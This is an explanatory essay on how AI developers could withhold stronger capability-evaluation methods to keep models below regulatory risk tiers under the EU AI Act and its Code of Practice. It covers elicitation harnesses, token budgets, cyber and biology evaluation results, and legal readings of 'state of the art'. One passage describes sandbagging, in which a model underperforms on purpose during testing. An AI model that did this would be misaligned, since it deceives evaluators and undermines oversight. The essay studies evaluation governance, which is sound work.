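# Strategic narrowing of the published state of the art in AI capability evaluation

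## Capability evaluations, elicitation and the laws that require them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, mostly to find out whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. European Union law requires this testing and requires it to keep pace with the state of the art, meaning the best methods in the field. The companies invent many of those methods. A company that finds a stronger test may therefore gain by keeping it secret, since a weaker recognised standard is easier to meet and makes the company's own models look less dangerous. Strategic narrowing of the published state of the art means withholding better tests to gain this advantage.

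### Why the result depends on elicitation

In a typical cyber evaluation, testers give a model practice targets with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks into. The count depends on both the model and how the testers run the test.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice server on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts and needs only one to work will record a success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second test is arguably more realistic, because an intruder who fails can often try again and can tell when an attempt has worked.

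Repeated attempts are one form of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several others. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. They can also place the model inside a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for the task. According to the Institute, research has found improvements comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training, though how much a given technique would help on a given dangerous task remains uncertain. The Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft,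 and says current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

A success in a capability evaluation is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If the model breaks into the server, testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts. Testing a model in a way that shows less than it can do is called under-elicitation, and testers cannot tell from a low score how much of it there was.

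Companies also differ in how much they disclose about their elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about models of that year. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts per task in cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI reported 12 in some of its cyber tests of GPT-5. Anthropic described rewriting its prompts after studying failures in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry is "Not Mentioned". Outsiders can compare only what companies choose to describe, and a developer may elicit carefully without reporting it.

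### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, places four duties on providers of the most advanced models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure digitally and physically. Under point (a), a provider must evaluate its model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The article does not prescribe a particular test, number of attempts or harness.

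Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a provider is a party that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Article 55 binds only providers whose models carry systemic risk, meaning risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). CSET gave GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, as examples.

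The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties wrote that they had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They doubted that the 10^25 threshold, which had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, would stay suitable. If they were right about the number, the companies that must meet the state of the art overlap heavily with those best placed to advance it, because they have the strongest models and the computing power to experiment on them. Academic groups and government institutes also develop evaluation methods, so the overlap is not complete.

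The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. Some US states have also passed laws on frontier developers, including California with SB 53. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has compared SB 53 with the European rules.

### What signing the Code proves

Because Article 55 is so general, the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice to accompany it. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code"), published in July 2025, deals with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Companies that sign it promise to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", where the state of the art means, roughly, the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology beyond best practice.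 A recital, one of the explanatory clauses at the front, allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

A separate appendix covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and the way the company expects people to use the model.

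The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

Commentators disagree about the legal effect of signing the Code. CSET wrote that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company which follows the Code complies with the Act, but DLA Piper's lawyers wrote that it brings no such legal presumption. The lawyers' view is better supported, because Samwald and colleagues state among the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission may still conclude that it does not.

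Signing the Code still has practical benefits. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. This would free them from their commitments under the Code, but the duty in Article 55 would still apply, including its reference to the state of the art.

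### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could talk to providers but could not penalise them. The enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for general-purpose models, took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Joel Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence. The office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

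The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent, it would exceed €9 billion.

It is much less clear how soon a company might face such a fine for weak testing. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which are working conversations with providers, its "first tool of choice". The office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and in November it was still analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Christoph also considers the office badly understaffed,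 and cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. Before penalising a company because its evaluations fell short of the state of the art, the office would have to establish what the state of the art was. With a small staff, it would presumably rely on what developers and researchers have published.

### The case of Developer A

A hypothetical company, Developer A, tests its new model on 100 cyber tasks. The model solves 22 of them with the best published method, meaning one that outsiders can read about and apply. It solves 46 with a harness that A's engineers built and nobody outside the company knows about.

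Company A has decided in advance that a model belongs in its high-risk tier if it solves 40 or more of these tasks. The Code leaves that decision largely to the company. In it, Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to define their own tiers, which must be measurable, be based on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require. The choice of method therefore determines which safeguards the model needs. With a score of 22, the model is well below the tier and the company can release it with its ordinary safeguards, but with a score of 46 it needs stronger and presumably more expensive ones.

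The Code partly remedies this by requiring signatories to add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for possible under-elicitation. A's score is 22 and the tier starts at 40, so any margin smaller than 18 tasks leaves the model below the tier. Someone who knew only the published method might honestly consider a margin of ten cautious, but A's engineers know that the gap between the two methods is 24. The margin would work if A used this private knowledge to set its size, but an outsider checking A's reasoning would have no obvious reason to object to ten.

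A could dispute the figure of 46 by arguing that the test should reflect what real attackers can do, and that no criminal gang has a harness like A's. This is a serious argument, and the Code's requirement to match the capabilities of potential misusers partly supports it. The AI Security Institute likewise notes that malicious actors vary widely in technical skill, expertise and computing power. But the argument needs evidence about attackers, and it weakens over time because other people may find the same technique while the model is still in use. A can also hardly make the argument in public without revealing that the better method exists.

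### What counts as narrowing

Narrowing is conduct by a developer that keeps the recognised state of the art weaker than the best method the developer knows. Developer A could do this in three ways, separately or in combination.

The simplest approach is to withhold the method. A publishes nothing about its harness, so 22 remains the best result anyone else knows how to get.

If a regulator or a researcher asks about its methods, A can claim a reason for keeping them confidential, and the claim may be true. It may call the harness a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is kept secret. Or it may say the harness poses an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, arguing that a harness that makes a model better at breaking into computers would also help people who want to do so.

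A can also influence how the standard is described, without involving the harness. In a consultation, a technical committee or its own safety documents, it might describe state-of-the-art cyber testing as giving one model a command line and a fixed number of attempts. That description would exclude A's private method and a similar method that someone else published.

The definition covers what A does, whatever its reasons. A developer that stays silent about a truly dangerous technique is narrowing the state of the art, and may be right to do so. Narrowing is strategic when the developer does it partly to keep the standard weaker, and that motive is hard for outsiders to establish. A can also narrow the state of the art without deceiving the AI Office. It could report the 46 to the office in confidence, and other developers would still test their models with the method that yields 22.

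Several other things can look like narrowing. One is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. A's testers then get a low score, and A knows no more than outsiders about what the model can really do. Signatories' elicitation methods have to minimise this kind of deception. The remedy for sandbagging is better testing techniques, whereas in narrowing the company already has them.

Careless testing is harder to distinguish from strategic narrowing. Suppose A's team used an outdated harness, or gave up after a few prompts, and never discovered that the model could solve 46 tasks. The published score would still be 22 and the public would be no better informed, so a low score alone cannot show that a developer has narrowed anything. Evidence of narrowing would have to come from internal test results, messages or employee testimony, because the difference lies in what people at A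 knew.

A leading company can also try to raise the standard. If A's harness needs a lot of computing time, A might publish it and urge regulators to make it compulsory, knowing that smaller competitors would struggle to afford it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Here A wants the recognised state of the art to be as demanding as possible, which is the opposite of narrowing, but the same company could have reason to do both. It might press for costly tests in areas where its own models pass easily, and keep quiet about its cyber harness because that harness would put its new model in the high-risk tier.

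## Whose knowledge counts as the state of the art

Developer A's model solves 46 tasks with the private harness and 22 with the best published method. Whether A may rely on the lower score depends on whose knowledge counts as the state of the art. The phrase could mean the methods available to the public, those a competent expert could find, those the industry accepts in practice, or the best method the developer itself knows. Only the last definition clearly includes the harness.

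Article 55 does not define "state of the art". According to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Berlin think tank interface, lawmakers kept the requirement broad on purpose because specific rules for a fast-moving technology can become obsolete before anyone implements them. Lawmakers in other fields have faced the same problem, and courts have spent decades interpreting similar phrases. Their decisions show what each reading of Article 55 would require of a company like A, though they do not settle which reading is correct.

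### Public knowledge and accessible knowledge

Patent law has the most mechanical definition of the state of the art. Only a new invention can receive a patent, and under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention an invention is not new if it is part of the state of the art. Article 54(2) defines this as everything made available to the public before the filing date, by writing, speech, use or any other means. The language and obscurity of a source do not matter, so a thesis on the open shelf of one library counts even if nobody has read it. A method that one company uses in secret is excluded, however good it is.

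On this reading, A's harness stays outside the state of the art as long as A keeps it secret. It might enter the state of the art if A sold a product that contained it, because the European Patent Office treats a product's workings as public if a skilled buyer could discover them by examining the product. Customers could learn much less about a harness that ran on A's own servers.

Patent law has a different purpose from Article 55, though. It stops people from claiming exclusive rights over things the public already has, so it makes sense to ignore secrets, from which the public has gained nothing. Patent law also makes secrecy risky, since a competitor who later invents the same thing may be able to patent it. The AI Act doesn't discourage secrecy in this way, because A gives up no right under it by keeping the harness to itself.

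Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, takes accessible knowledge as its starting point. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a producer could escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time the product went into circulation was not enough to discover the defect. The United Kingdom's version depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission thought this was too lenient and took the UK to the Court of Justice.

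The Court dismissed the case in 1997 (*Commission v United Kingdom*, C-300/95), largely because the Commission had not shown that British courts were misapplying the directive. It nevertheless explained that the defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, provided that it was accessible at the time. A producer cannot rely on its industry's usual practice or on what it happened to know itself.

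Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had used two hypothetical researchers to explain when knowledge is accessible. One works at an American university and publishes in an international journal in English, so a European manufacturer can fairly be expected to hear of the results. The other works in Manchuria and publishes in Chinese, in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian study. He was stricter about minority opinions. If even one expert had warned of the defect somewhere accessible, the producer could no longer call the risk unforeseeable.

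The Manchurian study would count as part of the state of the art in patent law, but probably not in product liability. The difference between the two standards may be small in AI evaluation, since researchers post most of their work online and translation is easy, but a useful technique can still go unnoticed in a forum post or an obscure code repository.

Knowledge can also be inaccessible because a company hides it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case about blood infected with hepatitis C, Mr Justice Burton suggested that unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory would not be accessible. That is sensible if the defendant is a different company that could not have seen the research, but much less so if the defendant did the research itself and had access to the results. The second situation did not arise in *Commission v United Kingdom*.

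The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 11 keeps the defence, and a recital sets the standard as the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, not the company's actual knowledge. The drafters presumably wanted to stop companies from pleading ignorance. Read literally, though, the wording might also help a company that knew more than everyone else, and a defendant in A's position would probably argue that it does.

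### Accepted practice and superior knowledge

In its *Kalkar* decision of 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of technical standard. The case concerned the licensing of a fast breeder reactor, a type of nuclear plant that was new to Germany.

The least demanding level is the generally recognised rules of technology. An authority applying it only has to find out what most practitioners accept, which is fairly easy, but accepted rules lag behind technical progress. The next level, the state of technology (*Stand der Technik*), sets the standard at the front of technical development. A measure can then be compulsory before most practitioners have adopted it, and officials have to engage with the experts' disputes and decide for themselves what is necessary and feasible.

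German law held nuclear plants to the most demanding standard, the state of science and technology. The operator had to take every precaution that was necessary according to the latest science, and if engineers could not yet build them, the authority had to refuse the licence. The court upheld this standard even though the legislature had left its content open, because it thought a rigid rule would make it harder to keep protection up to date.

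The German text of Article 55 uses *Stand der Technik*, which suggests that a provider is not allowed to wait until the rest of the industry accepts a better test. This is only weak evidence, because EU law gives its terms their own meaning and treats all language versions as equally authentic. It is no evidence about the Code, whose only official version is in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

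*Kalkar* is less helpful about secrets. The court was deciding how far ahead of common practice the law may push a company. It assumed that officials could find out what the engineers knew, which might not be true of A's harness.

The idea that a company must act on its own superior knowledge comes from the law of negligence. In the English case *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a factory worker had died of cancer after years of contact with mineral oil. Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer may generally follow recognised practice, but that one with greater than average knowledge of a risk may have to take greater than average precautions. Under this rule, A could not defend the 22 by pointing to its competitors, because it knows about the 46. But a company that searches hard for dangerous capabilities takes on heavier duties than one that does not, so the rule discourages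 searching unless the law also obliges everyone to do it.

### Developer A under each reading

Suppose the other large developers accept a simpler method than the best published one, and A's model solves only 17 tasks with it. Suppose also that a competent engineer could easily find the best published method. The high-risk tier still starts at 40 tasks.

| What counts as the state of the art | A's score | In the high-risk tier? | If A publishes its harness |
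|---|---|---|---|
| Methods available to the public | 22 | No | A's score under the standard rises to 46 at once |
| Methods a competent expert could find | 22 | No | It rises to 46 once experts can fairly be expected to know the harness |
| Methods the industry accepts | 17 | No | It rises to 46 only if other developers accept the harness |
| The best method A knows | 46 | Yes | Nothing changes for A |

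If the law defines the state of the art by public, findable or accepted methods, A's model stays below the tier, and publishing the harness would sooner or later push it in, so A has a reason to withhold it. If the law defines it by A's own knowledge, A has to use the harness whether or not it publishes, so secrecy doesn't reduce its own duties. A might still want to keep the harness from competitors for ordinary commercial reasons. The drawback of this second standard is enforcement, since an official would have to find out what A knows.

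The score of 22 for findable methods may be too generous to A. The defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect with accessible knowledge, and experts can combine what they have read. If A's harness joins three published techniques in a fairly obvious way, A would struggle to argue that nobody else could have discovered what the model can do. The argument is more plausible if the harness rests on an unpublished idea.

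### The definitions in the Code

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define best practice as whatever providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk accept at a given time as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. The state of the art is the "forefront" of the field and goes beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it may draw on best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art.

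Providers therefore determine best practice themselves. They cannot accept a method they have never seen, so A's harness cannot become best practice while A keeps it secret. Even when developers describe their methods, it is hard to tell which ones they collectively accept. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported results over five attempts per task in some of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, fewer than OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in cyber tests. These tests are too different to compare fairly, and the figures do not show that providers agree on a best number of attempts.

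In the Code, the state of the art goes beyond best practice, so the term cannot simply mean what the industry accepts, and A cannot defend a weak test merely by showing that every competitor uses it. Choosing among the remaining meanings is harder because the definition does not mention publication, accessibility or the signatory's own knowledge.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines another part of the Code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It uses the normal methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the provision. The same methods can be tried on the term "state of the art".

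In ordinary English, the forefront of research can include work inside a company's laboratory. People often say a company is at the forefront of a field before it has published much about its work.

The surrounding text favours A. If some methods go beyond the state of the art, then the state of the art cannot be the best method that anyone has, and a harness known to one company fits naturally among the "more innovative" methods. The words "at least" in the signatories' promise set a minimum, so A may use its better harness but does not have to. The drafters also define a "similar model" by what the signatory can tell from "public and/or private information", which suggests that they mentioned private information when they wanted it to count, and they do not mention it in the definition of the state of the art. That omission is limited evidence, because the definition also leaves out the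 word "published", which the drafters use elsewhere, in the example qualifications for evaluation staff.

A purposive reading favours counting what A knows as part of the state of the art. In one recital, Samwald and colleagues ask for an interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a company that sets aside its best measurement of a risk assesses that risk badly. Other recitals encourage providers to advance the state of the art and mention the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but they don't create a duty to publish.

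A stronger objection to A's conduct holds however "state of the art" is defined. The Code describes elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", and it requires signatories to use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. A knows that its model can solve 46 tasks. It can perhaps call the published method state of the art, but it can hardly claim that a test which misses more than half of those tasks minimises that risk. Evaluation methods must also be appropriate for the model and the risk, and a method hardly seems "suitable" if the company using it knows that it gives a misleadingly low score.

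A's private knowledge also matters for one of the Code's exemptions. A company can avoid some duties, including independent external evaluation, by showing that its new model is no more dangerous than an older one that has already passed an assessment. Part of the proof is that the new model scores no higher on state-of-the-art benchmarks. But the company must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased. If the harness works much better with the new model than with the old one, A has such grounds, even if the published benchmarks show no difference.

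On the most plausible reading of the Code, a secret harness is not yet part of the state of the art, but a signatory that ignores the harness's results probably breaches related duties. That breach may be hard to prove. Signatories must be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office, whether it was best practice, state of the art or something more innovative, but the provision does not expressly require them to list the better methods they rejected. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has to satisfy only the undefined phrase "state of the art" in Article 55, although the office may well judge its tests against the Code.

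### What regulators and scholars have said about the term

The AI Office appears to have published no guidance on how to decide what is state of the art. The European Commission's page about the Code describes the safety chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices", but for elicitation the chapter lists only general techniques, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering and varying the computing power used during the test. It does not specify a harness or a number of attempts. According to the page, a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is supposed to help companies apply the Code coherently.

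Technical standards could eventually supply the detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that lawmakers expected experts to write down the Act's state-of-the-art methods and update the documents as those methods change. But companies may ignore such standards and interpret the law for themselves, and interface points out that European standards bodies can take years to produce one.

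Legal scholars have begun working on the question. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces a commentary starting with the chapter of the Act that contains Article 55. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation, and the contributors try to set out the strongest arguments for each.

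Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) give the most direct treatment of the term in a 17-author policy memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They observe that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to choose between competing claims about the state of the art. They argue that the wider expert community, including academics and civil society groups, should settle such claims, and that providers' own practice should not be decisive. Co-author Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Her role gives the memo some credibility as a reading of the text, though it has no legal force.

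Eder and colleagues propose three criteria, which The Future Society (2026), a co-publisher of the memo, explains in a summary. Availability means providers could feasibly adopt the method now. This criterion is closer to *Stand der Technik* than to the nuclear standard in *Kalkar*, which could require a precaution that no one was yet able to build. Proportionality means the method balances effectiveness and burden well, with more burden justified where the risk is high or uncertain. Verifiability means independent experts can scrutinise the method and, for empirical tests, reproduce the results.

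A's harness does poorly on these criteria while it stays secret. It is technically feasible, since A has built it, but other providers cannot adopt a method they do not know about. Nobody outside A has reproduced the 46, so the result fails on verifiability. Whether the harness is proportionate would depend on how much computing time it needs, which outsiders also cannot judge. The memo therefore comes close to accessible knowledge as understood in *Commission v United Kingdom*, with the extra condition that someone independent has checked the method.

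The Future Society says partial disclosure may be enough where the details would create a security risk. It recommends a secure channel for submitting evidence and a register of state-of-the-art measures with restricted access to sensitive entries. The AI Office could then recognise A's harness without revealing how it works, but only if someone submits it. Only A knows about the harness, and A has the least interest in having it on the register. The Future Society does not recommend a duty to use the channel, so the process would work well with a developer that wants to share its method safely, but much less well with one that is narrowing on purpose.

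### Matching attackers and matching the product

Appendix 3.2 of the Code limits how much this uncertainty can help A, because its two minimum duties do not depend on what anyone has published. Those duties are to match what potential misusers could do and to match the model's expected use.

A company determines which attackers to match from risk scenarios that it writes itself. If A's scenario features a lone amateur, the published method may be good enough. But the Code's description of cyber risk covers both making attacks easier for newcomers and increasing the impact of the most serious operations, so a set of scenarios with only amateurs would look incomplete.

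A different part of the Code, on protecting models from theft, gives some idea of what a capable criminal group could do. Samwald and colleagues describe non-state attackers there as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. This description is a reasonable starting point for misuse too, though A isn't obliged to use it. If three of A's engineers built the harness in two months, a group of that size could very likely build something similar, and A would have to test at or near 46. If the harness took fifty engineers a year, the duty might not cover it. The duty also might not cover a method that involves retraining the model in a way that requires its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), unless A plans to release the weights or has reason to think attackers could steal them.

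The duty to match expected use is easier to apply. Testers must give the model scaffolding (a harness) and tools equivalent to those it will have in practice. The company must consider any AI system into which it plans to build the model, or is considering building it. It must also consider systems that already use similar models, if it knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. The European Commission cites this paragraph of the Code, in an answer about AI agents, which can act on their surroundings as well as produce text, as one of the places where the Code deals with agentic use.

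For A, the result depends on how the harness is used or might be used. If A sells a security product that contains it, the evaluation has to include an equivalent harness, and the score is 46. The same probably applies if A's own staff use it to look for weaknesses in the company's software, because the glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory. Even a serious internal proposal to add the harness to a product might be enough, since the duty covers integrations that a company is only considering. If A knows that a customer has built an equivalent harness around its previous model, A would need a good reason to exclude the same use of the new one. The duty does not cover a harness that only the evaluation team uses, if there is no plan to use it for anything else.

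A could still test with a weaker harness and call it equivalent to the one in its product. Or it might have no plans for the harness when it runs the tests and add it to the product a year later. The Code partly addresses this by requiring that the safety margin allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and that signatories keep testing their models over time. However, the tests between full assessments can be lighter and do not have to meet the elicitation requirements in Appendix 3.2.

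Withholding a method can therefore lower the standard A has to meet only if A also keeps the method out of its product, which is expensive when the method is good. Customers would pay for a harness that more than doubles the number of tasks a model can solve. To keep its evaluation score at 22, A would have to give up that revenue, and it would probably lose business to any competitor that found and sold a similar technique.

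Other methods have little commercial value, so A could withhold them without losing sales. For example, A might make thousands of attempts at each task, at a cost no customer would accept. It might fine-tune the model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, or train it on weapons material that no legitimate product needs. The incentive to narrow is strongest for these methods. A determined attacker might also try them, so the duty to match attackers may still cover some of them, depending on how much skill, money and access to the model they require.

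## How much the evaluation method changes the result

Developer A's private harness raises its model's score from 22 tasks to 46. A gap like that affects regulation only if it moves the model over a threshold, so the gain must be large and the model must already be close to the threshold. Researchers have measured gains in several fields, but only from disclosed methods, so nobody outside the companies knows how far the best private methods outperform the published ones.

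### The same model in two harnesses

In September 2026, the choice of harness made an unusually large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. The table compares the two at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

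| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is at least about 36 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, its run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness.

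In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Two months earlier, OpenAI had explained why this matters, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its account.

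Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The adapter is closer to what Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires, because signatories must match a model's expected use and OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in its own products. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other causes confusion. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

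ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, not dangerous capability. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world. Ordinary memory settings can change a score by more than 30 points, but a regulator cannot infer from these results how much the same settings would add to a model's ability to break into a network.

### Gains in cyber tests

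The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this more directly in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by varying how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process before testers stop it. AISI and the security company Irregular ran their private cyber tests with much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10, and every attempt cost less than $60, so a criminal could easily afford this kind of elicitation.

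AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If each doubling added four percentage points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, would add about 17 points. That would be enough to cross a threshold ten points away but not one forty points away. As a hypothetical example, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a risk assessment.

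*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Its cyber tests included 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system. All ten models that attempted these tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

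AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses such results as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon on cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. AISI used the 2.5-million-token budget for its own published trend in cyber capability, so the lower figure reflects a method that evaluators use in practice.

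The measured gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the baseline budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues compared their largest budgets with the upper end of what evaluators already allow on the same benchmarks, and found average gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. The gain over the usual budget was 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 0.3 points on a medical benchmark. A developer gains little by withholding a method that improves only on a weak baseline, because the relevant comparison is with the best method others already use.

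Attackers can also improve a model cheaply by other means. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took a small open model that solved 58% of a set of high-school hacking tasks on an average single attempt. They tried five techniques:

- sampling repeated attempts;
- allowing more steps per attempt;
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure;
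- fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successes;
- having the model redesign its harness.

Eight hours of computing on one graphics processor, costing less than $36, improved the result by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Rewriting the prompt worked best.

Part of this gain comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That is fair when an attacker can restart from the same position, as when analysing a copied program, but much less fair against a login page that locks the account after a few failures. Larger budgets don't help with every kind of security work either. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), they raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but on a defensive benchmark the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones.

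### Gains in biology tests

There are fewer measurements in biology, and the gains look more modest. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can design mutations that pose a biosecurity risk. The models' average risk score rose from 0.359 when they answered once to 0.475 when they could use tools over several rounds, an increase of about a third. Models with low initial scores tended to gain more, but this may partly be a statistical artefact, because a score that is low by chance leaves more room for apparent improvement.

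*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough published attempt to maximise a model's dangerous capabilities. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI imitated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser, using its best internal techniques.

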